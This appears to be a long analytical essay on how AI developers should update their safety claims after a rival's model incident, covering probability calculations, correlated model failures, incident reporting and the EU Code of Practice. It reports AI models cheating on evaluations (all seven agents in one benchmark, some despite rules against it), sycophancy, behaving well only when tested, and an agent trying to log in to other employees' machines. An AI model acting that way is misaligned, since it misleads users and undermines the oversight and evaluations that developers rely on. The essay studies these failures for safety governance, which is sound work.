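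Even a large test may prove little about rare faults. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result on 520 prompts should shift a developer's beliefs. The result favours a misbehaviour rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. So if A's incident shows that the fault is rarer than B had assumed, B's clean result loses most of its value even though the test has no flaw.

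These calculations also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an example that relies on this assumption. It starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and supposes that a misaligned model would misbehave on 1% of tasks. If the model passes all of roughly 1,000 tests, the odds of misalignment fall to less than 1 in 20,000. The paper calls this argument naive, because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only there. An incident in which A's model behaved well only in tests would reduce B's trust in every test that B's own model could recognise.

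B may also want to count clean results from its previous model or from easier tasks, but these deserve only partial weight. In an example about self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 failure-free runs in one setting can count as about 120 in another. That ratio depends on the example's assumptions, so B couldn't apply it directly.

### What a diagnosis is worth

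An investigation into A's incident could change B's figure more than any of this. The table shows how the chance that B's model is faulty depends on what B believes about the cause and how sensitive B's test is.

| What B believes about the cause | No test | Clean test, 80% sensitivity | Clean test, 30% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A's incident: 10% chance of a shared cause | 6.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
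| After the incident, cause unknown | 37.3% | 10.6% | 29.4% |
| Investigation confirms a shared cause | 50% | 16.7% | 41.2% |
| Investigation lowers the chance of a shared cause back to 10% | 6.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% |

With the better test, B's figure ends up at either 1.4% or 16.7%, depending on the diagnosis, a twelvefold difference. Doubting the test multiplies the figure by about 2.5 to 3.5, so the cause matters more. But doubt about the test can last longer than worry about a shared cause. If the investigation brings the chance of a shared cause back to 10% but B still doubts its test, the figure settles at 4.9% instead of returning to 1.4%.

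An investigation could leave B more confident than it was at the start. Suppose it shows that A's own mistake caused the fault and the shared method contributed nothing. The method had a chance to produce the fault at A and didn't, which is mild evidence that it never does. On the example's numbers, the chance of a shared cause drops from 10% to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should only restore confidence in a safety case or increase it. In this example, showing that the method didn't contribute to A's fault increases confidence, while showing that A's report was a false alarm only restores it.

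### Choosing the starting figure

The least certain number in the example is the 10% chance of a shared cause. If B starts with 1% instead, A's incident raises the chance that B's model is faulty from 2.5% to 11.7%, rather than to 37.3%. The model becomes about five times as likely to be faulty in both cases, so developers that disagree about the chance of a shared cause may still agree on roughly how much the risk has grown, though they could easily disagree about whether the resulting risk is tolerable.

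Reliability engineers can avoid picking one starting figure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) takes every starting belief that fits the available evidence, updates each one, and uses the worst result. If B can say only that the chance of a shared cause was between 1% and 10%, it would plan for 37.3%, or 10.6% after counting its clean test. This is cautious, but a developer that can't rule out much will always get an alarming answer.

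Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues describe a study based on interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen viewed quantitative methods negatively, and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone can reduce qualitative evidence to a single figure. Even the creators of Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues apply, think the absolute values mean little and recommend using them only for comparisons.

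The objection is a good reason not to write "10.6%" in a safety case, but a weaker reason not to use the calculation to decide what to do next. The table shows that learning the cause of A's fault would probably help B more than rerunning its existing test, and this holds for a wide range of starting figures.

### How strongly do models fail together?

The example also assumes that a shared cause gives each model a 50% chance of having the fault. Research on correlated failures supports including a shared cause but doesn't establish the 50% figure.

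Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models fail together predicted that all would fail on about 2%. Something seems to make all the models fail at once more often than the pairwise data would suggest, and one way to represent this is to add an explicit shared cause to the statistical model. But 17 problems is a small sample, and mistakes in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

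Using a different company's model gives little protection against shared errors. On one leaderboard covered by *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Coming from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

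Tieman and Markou measured how often pairs of models agreed on wrong answers beyond what chance would produce. This excess was about twice as large for the pairs with the most similar outputs as for the pairs with the least similar. B should therefore use a figure higher than 50% if its model closely resembles A's, and a lower one if it doesn't.

The closest published parallel to the worked example is *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), which studies AI systems that audit other AI systems built from some of the same components. It uses the "beta factor" from reliability engineering, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. Its model is stricter than the worked example because a common cause always makes both the auditor and the audited system fail. Under that assumption, with B's figure still starting at 6.8%, A's incident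 would raise it to 74%, about twice the worked example's result.

Their assumption makes sense for two systems that contain the same component. It fits two separately trained models less well, because a developer's choices can block a shared cause. Blank and colleagues showed this by swapping which answers counted as preferred in training.

Most of this research measures wrong answers, not flattery or cheating. Two models that make the same arithmetic mistakes won't necessarily tamper with the same tests. The findings therefore support the claim that models share causes of failure more strongly than they support a figure of 50% for cheating.

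### When every model already has the fault

A's incident changes B's figure so much because B began by thinking a shared cause was unlikely. If B had initially put the probability of a shared cause at 90%, the incident would have raised the probability that its model was faulty only from 45.2% to 49.8%.

Developers are close to this position for mild sycophancy and occasional cheating. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 54 models from eight companies on 30 decisions, and every model raised more points for what the user was already inclined to do than against it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. Gui found that nearly every coding model he tested looked for the answers to hard problems. After results like these, B learns almost nothing about whether its own model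 ever flatters or cheats from reading that another model does.

B can still learn from such a report how bad the behaviour can get. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the points it raised supporting the user's leaning. Talking to it still made people's decisions less extreme on average, apparently because it also raised points they had neglected. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the share rose to 77% and most of the moderating effect disappeared. B would therefore learn more from a report that a rival's model had become too sycophantic to clearly moderate people's decisions than from a report that it was sycophantic.

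Models also differ in how often they cheat. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on building models that make predictions from tables of data. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could score well by looking up earlier results for each of them, a method that doesn't work on new data. All seven agents cheated. Kimi K2.5 did so least often, in 20.8% of its runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often, in 76.1%. Opus 4.5, an earlier model from the same developer, had never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks, where the loopholes were mostly in the files and checks around the task rather than in the data.

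Kimi's low rate is less reassuring than it looks because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. When it did record some, it cheated 46.8% of the time. An explicit rule against such shortcuts reduced the average rate for all seven agents only from 60.2% to 54%. A developer whose safety claim relies on telling its model not to cheat has good reason to re-examine that claim, even if it already knew that models cheat.

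B can adapt the worked example by changing what counts as a fault. It can ask whether its model cheats on more than, say, a fifth of hard tasks, or continues after recognising that it is causing harm, rather than whether it ever cheats. B may be much less sure of those answers, so a rival's incident can once again change its estimate.

### Who looks, and who reports

Public reports are a poor guide to how often models misbehave. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of incidents reported depends on how willing people are to report, how much they use the system, and how often it causes harm per use.

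Suppose two developers' models each cheat once in every 1,000 runs. One developer does a million runs, catches 60% of the cheating and publishes 600 cases. The other does 100,000 runs, catches 5% and publishes five. The first model looks 120 times as bad, although both cheat at the same rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists this as a known bias in disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, since companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

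A single disclosure can also dominate the incident record. Mengesha and colleagues searched an incident database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure came from only 12 database entries, three of which each summarised many cases. One of those three was based on a statement by OpenAI. The increase reflects how companies and others report these cases more than how chatbots changed.

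A developer's silence is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a third developer, C, has published nothing. If B knew that C's model was free of the fault, that would be some evidence against a shared cause, and B's own figure would fall from 37.3% to 30.1%. But C may not have looked. If C had an 80% chance of finding and publishing the fault if there were one, its silence would lower the chance that its model is faulty from 37.3% to 10.6%, as a clean test would. If C monitors so little that it had only a 2.5% chance, its silence would lower the figure only to 36.7%.

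*Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected users' reports of AI misbehaviour from the social network X, concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest. Nobody can tell how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data. B may be able to ask C how it monitors its models, and the answer could be more useful than C's record of published incidents.

B also heard about A because A had an incident. With enough rivals, at least one will probably have a fault, even if they share no cause. If B has 20 rivals and each has a 2% chance of a fault from its own mistakes, there is a 33% chance that at least one has it. If B learns only that at least one of the 20 has the fault, its estimate of the chance that its own model has it should rise from 6.8% to about 14%, not 37.3%. The rise to 37.3% is right when B was already watching A in particular, for example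 because the two companies train their models in unusually similar ways.

### Several reports from one source

A second incident should raise B's figure further if it is independent of the first. In the worked example, learning that C's model is faulty as well as A's raises B's figure from 37.3% to 49.3%, because a shared cause is then almost certain. If A and C both traced their incidents to the same faulty test environment, as happened with Irregular's customers, the second report adds almost no information about their training. B may still learn a great deal from it about that test environment, which matters if B uses it too.

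Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for how many independent opinions a group of similar auditors is worth. The same arithmetic can serve as a rough guide for incident reports. If n reports have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Three reports with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.07. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred reports are worth slightly less than two.

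B should discount its reassuring evidence in the same way. If five reviewers use the same AI model to check B's test results, they may all miss the same fault. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises a similar concern that different alignment techniques may fail in the same ways. If B's training safeguards and its monitor share a weakness, B can't multiply their separate failure rates to get the chance that both fail.

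Running more clean tests can eventually lower confidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examined cases where an assessor can't be sure that tests are independent. A cautious assessor's confidence rises with the first failure-free tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero as the passes continue. Intuitively, a very long run of passes can suggest that the tests keep checking the same thing. If B responds to A's incident by running its old test another thousand times, it may learn very little about the fault that A found.

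## When should a developer reopen a safety claim after a rival's incident?

A developer that estimates a 10.6% chance that its model shares a rival's fault, as in the worked example, still has to decide how to respond. Spending a day comparing the rival's report with its own training records needs much less justification than taking the model off the market.

### Why a small doubt can justify a cheap check

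A response makes sense if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its cost. Let p be the developer's credence that its model has the fault, L the total harm if the model has it and the developer does nothing, s the share of that harm the response would prevent, and c the cost of the response. The developer should act when

p > c / (s · L).

The figures below are invented, with L set at $50 million.

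| Response | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search existing logs | $50,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Build and run a redesigned test | $1 million | 80% | 2.5% |
| Suspend the model | $20 million | 100% | 40% |

Given these costs, developer B's rise from 1.4% to 10.6% in the worked example makes a redesigned test worthwhile but is far from enough to justify suspension. B would pass 40% only if an investigation confirmed a shared cause and B's own test was weak or missing. The log search was already worth doing at 1.4%, but B may not have known what to search for until it read the rival's report.

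Suspension can also prevent less harm than it seems to. If the whole industry shares the cause, customers who lose access to B's model may switch to another with the same fault. If half the harm moves to other models, s falls to 50% and the threshold rises to 80%. A regulator that can act on every affected developer at once avoids this shift.

Shortening the suspension doesn't necessarily make it easier to justify. When harm builds up steadily, as it does with flattery, a three-day pause causes about a tenth as much disruption as a thirty-day one and prevents about a tenth as much harm, so a developer needs the same credence to justify either. Narrow restrictions usually prevent more harm for the disruption they cause. For example, a developer worried about break-ins can cut its test environments off from the internet for a week without taking anything away from its customers.

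### Matching the response to the evidence

| Response | What the developer does | Evidence that warrants it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare causes | Checks the rival's diagnosis against its own rewards, data, contractors and tests | Any credible report of a fault its model could have |
| Search logs | Looks for the behaviour in records of training, testing and use | A cause that is shared or still unknown, and behaviour that leaves traces |
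| Run redesigned tests | Recreates the conditions in which the rival's model failed | A likely shared cause, a similar test that missed the rival's fault, or no relevant test at all |
| Restrict or suspend | Removes a tool or feature, pauses training, or withdraws the model | The fault in its own model, or a confirmed shared cause of severe harm that its tests couldn't detect |

Someone who knows how the developer trained its model should make the comparison. After the Hugging Face incident, that person could have asked whether any training tasks had rewarded cheating, whether the developer gave its models impossible tasks, and whether its monitors were running during evaluations. The rival may revise its diagnosis, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did, so the developer should date its comparison and repeat it when the rival publishes more.

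A quick log search can miss things. Anthropic's July search missed things partly because the company wanted to disclose its incidents quickly and relied on AI agents to search the logs, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A clean result from such a search should lower a developer's estimate of the chance that it has a similar problem, but it is a poor reason to stop investigating if the possible harm is severe.

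Redesigned tests can check monitoring as well as behaviour. OpenAI replayed some situations in which one of its models had misbehaved during internal use, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one of those, the model had tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines. A rival could run a similar replay if the affected developer released enough of the original set-up, or it could build an imitation from the published account.

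OpenAI's decisions suggest how much evidence a developer wants before it suspends major work. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes its wider response to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore had a serious failure of its own and evidence that the next could be worse. A rival that had only read about the failure would have had a much weaker case for such a large pause.

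A lasting safeguard can also take a lot of resources. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A rival should probably find out whether its model has the problem before taking on permanent overhead like that, which is another reason to run the easy checks early.

### A rival of OpenAI in May 2025

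In its fuller account of the GPT-4o update in early May 2025, OpenAI blamed a reward based on thumbs-up ratings. A developer that had never used such a reward might have concluded that its own models were safe, even if it didn't test for sycophancy before release.

Comparing causes would have shown that the developer dismissed the incident too quickly. It could rule out the thumbs reward, but not whatever had made earlier versions of GPT-4o sycophantic. If it trained on human preferences, it shared one plausible cause of that earlier sycophancy. It should also have looked for other places where users' approval influenced its decisions, such as A/B tests that favoured whichever version people came back to more often. These tests can select a flattering model even if no training reward favours flattery.

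The missing sycophancy test mattered more than the missing reward, because without such a test the developer had almost no evidence for any claim that its model didn't flatter people. That was already true before OpenAI's incident, but the incident showed that the gap could have serious consequences. Closing it would have taken little effort, since Sharma and colleagues had described several sycophancy tests in 2023.

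A log search would have been less useful than it was for break-ins, because flattery can't be found by keyword. The developer could instead have taken a random sample of conversations in which users shared a plan or an opinion, and asked trained raters to mark replies that praised a bad idea. It could have compared samples from before and after its latest update to see whether such replies had become more common. If 10% of the earlier replies were sycophantic, about 700 conversations from each version would have given it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%.

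After the GPT-4o incident, it would have been an overreaction for another developer to withdraw its current model. GPT-4o's flattery was so extreme that users complained within days, and the other developer's users would probably have noticed anything comparable. But that developer had good reason to delay its next update, perhaps by a week or two, until a sycophancy test was ready. If the test had then shown the current model encouraging people to stop taking prescribed medicine, for example, the developer would have had evidence from its own model and should have rolled it back or restricted it.

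### The EU's rule on similar models

The European Union has published a rule that covers a rival's incident. Its Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet their legal duties for general-purpose AI, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models. Companies can comply in other ways, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators presume a company following the Code complies with the law. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

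Under Measure 1.3, a company that signs the Code must reassess its framework, meaning its overall procedures for managing severe risks, if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined them. Examples include serious incidents and near misses involving "similar models", but only if they are likely to indicate that the risks from one of the company's own models are unacceptable.

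Measure 7.6 concerns the Model Report, the closest thing in the Code to a standing safety claim. The report contains the company's justification for accepting a particular model's risks. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. One example of such grounds is that serious incidents or near misses involving "the model or a similar model have occurred". This time the Code sets no condition on what the incident indicates.

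Taken literally, that means a near miss at a rival could be enough. Measure 1.2 then calls for a full risk assessment, and an appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most of the evaluations. More plausibly, the incident is an example of grounds for doubting the justification, and a near miss with an unrelated cause gives no such grounds. The Code also lets companies keep any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. But a company and a regulator could still disagree because of the difference in wording.

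#### Is similarity the right test?

The glossary defines a similar model as one "assumed to have materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", based on the information available to the company. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances include the tools and access it has. The definition doesn't include how a developer trained the model.

If the cause of a rival's incident is still unknown, similar capability is a reasonable reason for a developer to check its own model. Outsiders can measure a rival model's capabilities but rarely know what rewards it was trained on. Models trained differently can also fail in the same way, since hard tasks lead many capable models to cheat.

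Propensities are harder to justify as a criterion for similarity. After a rival's model cheats, the developer wants to know whether its own model has the same propensity. If the two models count as similar only when their propensities are similar, the developer has to answer that question before the rule requires it to investigate. A developer that believes its model doesn't cheat could decide that the models aren't similar and leave its safety claim alone. The Code would work better if developers compared the models using what they knew before the incident.

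The definition can also miss shared causes, because a small model and a large one may differ greatly in capability even though the same contractor built their training tasks or the same third model wrote their example answers. It can be too broad as well. Two equally capable models count as similar if people assume they behave alike, even when one developer has closed the loophole that caused the other's problem.

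Under a better rule, a developer would compare its training with the rival's when the cause of the incident is known, and compare capabilities instead when it isn't. The Code already allows for part of this. Another ground in Measure 7.6 covers developments that materially undermine the external validity of a company's evaluations, meaning how well the results predict behaviour outside the test. If a rival's faulty model passed the same benchmark, this ground could apply however different the models are.

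#### When good news transfers

Appendix 2 of the Code covers the opposite case, in which one model's safety counts in favour of another. A company can do less work on a "similarly safe or safer model" if it has already assessed a suitable reference model. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that shows that Opus is safe, applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, and then has very little left to do for them.

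The company needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its architecture, safeguards and tendencies. It automatically has this for its own models. For a rival's model, it would need everything necessary for a full assessment, including the parameters. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on tests of relevant capabilities, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk.

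A company needs far more information to rely on a rival's evidence of safety than to treat a rival's incident as a warning. This makes sense because wrongly assuming that a model is safe can do more harm than an unnecessary check. A rival's incident can also affect several of a company's models at once. If the incident gave the company reasonable grounds to think the risks of its Opus-like model were unacceptable, that model would no longer qualify as a safe reference for the smaller models. The company would then have six months to find another reference or complete the work it had skipped.

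The Code fits reward hacking better than sycophancy. Its list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyber attacks, so a model that breaks out of a test environment is clearly covered. "Harmful manipulation" means strategic attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, which doesn't describe everyday flattery. But the Code lists public mental health among the other risks companies should consider, and serious harm to a person's mental health can count as a serious incident. A flattering model that encouraged a user's delusions could therefore fall under the rule.

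### What companies do now

Anthropic and OpenAI both consider incidents elsewhere to some extent, but neither company's published approach gives a rival's incident the same role as Measure 7.6 does.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that undiscovered severe misalignment is very unlikely to be pervasive in its models. It cites experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, features of the models' actual training, and alignment tests. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The company has reportedly become less confident in the argument from its experiments since the Hugging Face incident. That would make sense, because OpenAI's agents misbehaved severely although nobody had deliberately trained them to.

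The argument from earlier models assumes that similar training tends to produce similar behaviour. Anthropic's first report of this kind, in 2025, went further by extending its assessment to future models within a specified scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes. A developer that reasons this way can't consistently ignore a failure at a rival with similar training. It can give that failure less weight than one in its own models, which probably have more in common with each other. Huang and Cai found that an earlier checkpoint of Tülu 3 predicted its behaviour better than a sibling did, which supports weighting the two differently.

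The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's individual claims would imply a "very low" risk, but the company settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty. Raising the overall rating is a sensible way to account for doubts that nobody can tie to a particular claim, which could include doubts raised by a rival's incident. But a one-step change in the rating doesn't show which test to redesign. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it found the open internet connections in its own evaluations only after events at OpenAI prompted it to check.

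An outside reviewer may have little information to work with. In METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check whether the cause of OpenAI's incident was also present in Anthropic's training. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

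OpenAI's governance framework, written to satisfy the EU Code and California law, addresses rivals' incidents less directly than the Code does. OpenAI says it may update a Model Report "in the event of a serious incident", but doesn't mention near misses or similar models. It assesses the whole framework at least once a year, and "other incidents affecting the industry" are among the factors it considers. The framework also allows lighter evaluations when OpenAI has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. A rival's incident can change what OpenAI has reason to believe about its own model, even though the model itself is unchanged, so OpenAI could use this provision.

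A yearly assessment is too slow for a fault that may already affect users. OpenAI's newer practices offer better opportunities to reconsider a safety claim. OpenAI says its September guidelines would require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so the staff who prepare it could look at rivals' recent incidents each time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes reviews before staff start using a research model and again before its release. Reviewers could ask at both points whether an incident elsewhere has weakened the safety case.

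Companies already read each other's reports. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a developer that appears to be OpenAI answered yes when asked whether it uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to identify risks. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also argues that its own failures have lessons for everyone, and cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. That argument is hard to reconcile with treating rivals' incidents as an optional input.

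### The details a rival needs are often secret

To know whether its own models share the cause of a rival's incident, a developer needs to know which rewards the rival used, how the rival built its training tasks, and which tests the affected model passed. Companies most want to protect these details. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed text that could help people misuse its models, as well as commercially sensitive text if publishing it wouldn't benefit the public enough to justify the loss. Anthropic makes that judgement, but much of the benefit of publishing would go to its rivals.

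The August report also leaves out an entire incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude reviewed the unredacted text, judged the incident important, and said Anthropic could publish it in some form. Anthropic says it discloses failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same ones, but they can't check for an incident they don't know about.

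#### What regulators receive

Regulators get more information than rival developers do. Under the Code, companies describe each model's training method and data to the EU's AI Office at a high level, and after a serious incident they must also send it a root cause analysis. The AI Office could therefore notice that two companies share a cause when neither company can. The Code also expects companies to take account of relevant information from the AI Office, so the office could warn a developer to check a certain kind of reward without naming the company that had the problem.

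The information may arrive late. An initial report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but the root cause can wait for the final report, up to 60 days after the company resolves the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies must first report what they know and record what is missing. The delay may improve the diagnosis, but rivals need some warning sooner. The chapter's lead drafters also worried that the AI Office had too few staff and that nobody there was assigned to monitor frontier AI developments.

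US state laws require less detail about causes. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a limit of 72 hours. Both laws focus on severe dangers. California's law covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Ordinary flattery and most cheating on programming tasks wouldn't qualify. California's public summaries will be anonymous and combine many incidents, which protects companies but makes it hard for a rival to recognise a cause it shares.

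#### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gives companies a more direct way to warn each other. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such an agreement is better suited to security holes, which one company can describe and another can fix, than to badly balanced rewards, because a useful warning about a reward might reveal how a company trains its models.

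A developer can give a useful warning without disclosing its whole training recipe. OpenAI never published the weight it gave to the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but rivals could still learn what to look for from its account of the GPT-4o update. A short notice could list the type of reward, the source of the data, any outside contractor, the conditions that triggered the behaviour and the tests that missed it, and most of these details would reveal little about the recipe.

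An outside assessor with access to both the developer and its rival might recognise a shared cause that neither company could see. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company, and METR also has an agreement with Anthropic. An assessor would need permission to pass on a warning, and a company may not want its assessor sharing what it learns with a competitor. The companies could agree in advance on a few yes-or-no questions that an assessor may answer, such as whether a particular contractor built the affected environment.

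Regulators can also ask every company to check without establishing a shared cause. In December 2025, dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release and for published timelines for detecting and responding to such outputs. This resembles the FAA's fuel tank rule, except that the letter isn't binding. The request was reasonable because sycophancy had already turned up in many models and testing for it costs little compared with withdrawing a product. But a general request to test for sycophancy is less useful than a precise account of what went wrong.

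### The case against reassessing every time

A duty to reassess after every incident could easily become unmanageable. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six incidents in one announcement in September 2026. If ten developers each disclosed six a year, every developer would have to consider 54 rival incidents. Evaluating each for 20 days would take 1,080 working days a year, so every developer would have more than four evaluations running at any time. Full safety arguments take even longer. Anthropic's first one, a 60-page report, took six months and needed information from hundreds of people, according to Bowman.

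Reopening safety claims after every rival's incident would mostly turn up nothing, and it would take time from people who could be investigating faults their own company already has reason to suspect. If nearly every review ends with no change, staff may also stop reading carefully and start copying the conclusion from the last one.

These objections weigh heavily against a full reassessment after every incident, but only slightly against a brief comparison of causes. At two days each, 54 comparisons would take 108 working days, less than half of one person's working year. If one in ten led to a redesigned test, the developer would run five or six extra tests a year. It could reduce the work further by grouping incidents with the same cause, so that three reports about one contractor's faulty environment would need only one comparison.

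A duty could also make companies less open. If a "serious incident" creates work for the whole industry, a company has a reason to call its own incident something milder. Companies may also worry that a detailed diagnosis will help regulators or people suing them. The Code states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but that may not reassure a company's lawyers. A company responding to a rival's incident could also delay its duty by not looking very hard for reasons to update its Model Report, because the time allowed for an update starts only once the company becomes aware of the grounds for one. However, the Code does require companies to review sources such as news reports and incident databases.

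How much a rule would reduce openness depends on which companies it burdens. A duty to compare falls on the companies that read a report, so it gives the company that wrote it little new reason to stay silent. It may even encourage disclosure, because Anthropic wants others to check for the failures it reports and can't currently count on them to do so. A rule that allowed a company to be punished for its first disclosure would be much more likely to discourage the next one.

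A workable duty would require a developer to compare causes after every credible incident and record its reasons for investigating further or stopping. The developer would have to run better tests if it found a likely shared cause or learned that a test it relies on had missed the fault. A regulator could inspect the recorded reasons without demanding a new safety case each time. The developer would still have to make difficult judgements when a rival withheld the cause, but it couldn't treat the missing information as evidence that its own model was fine.
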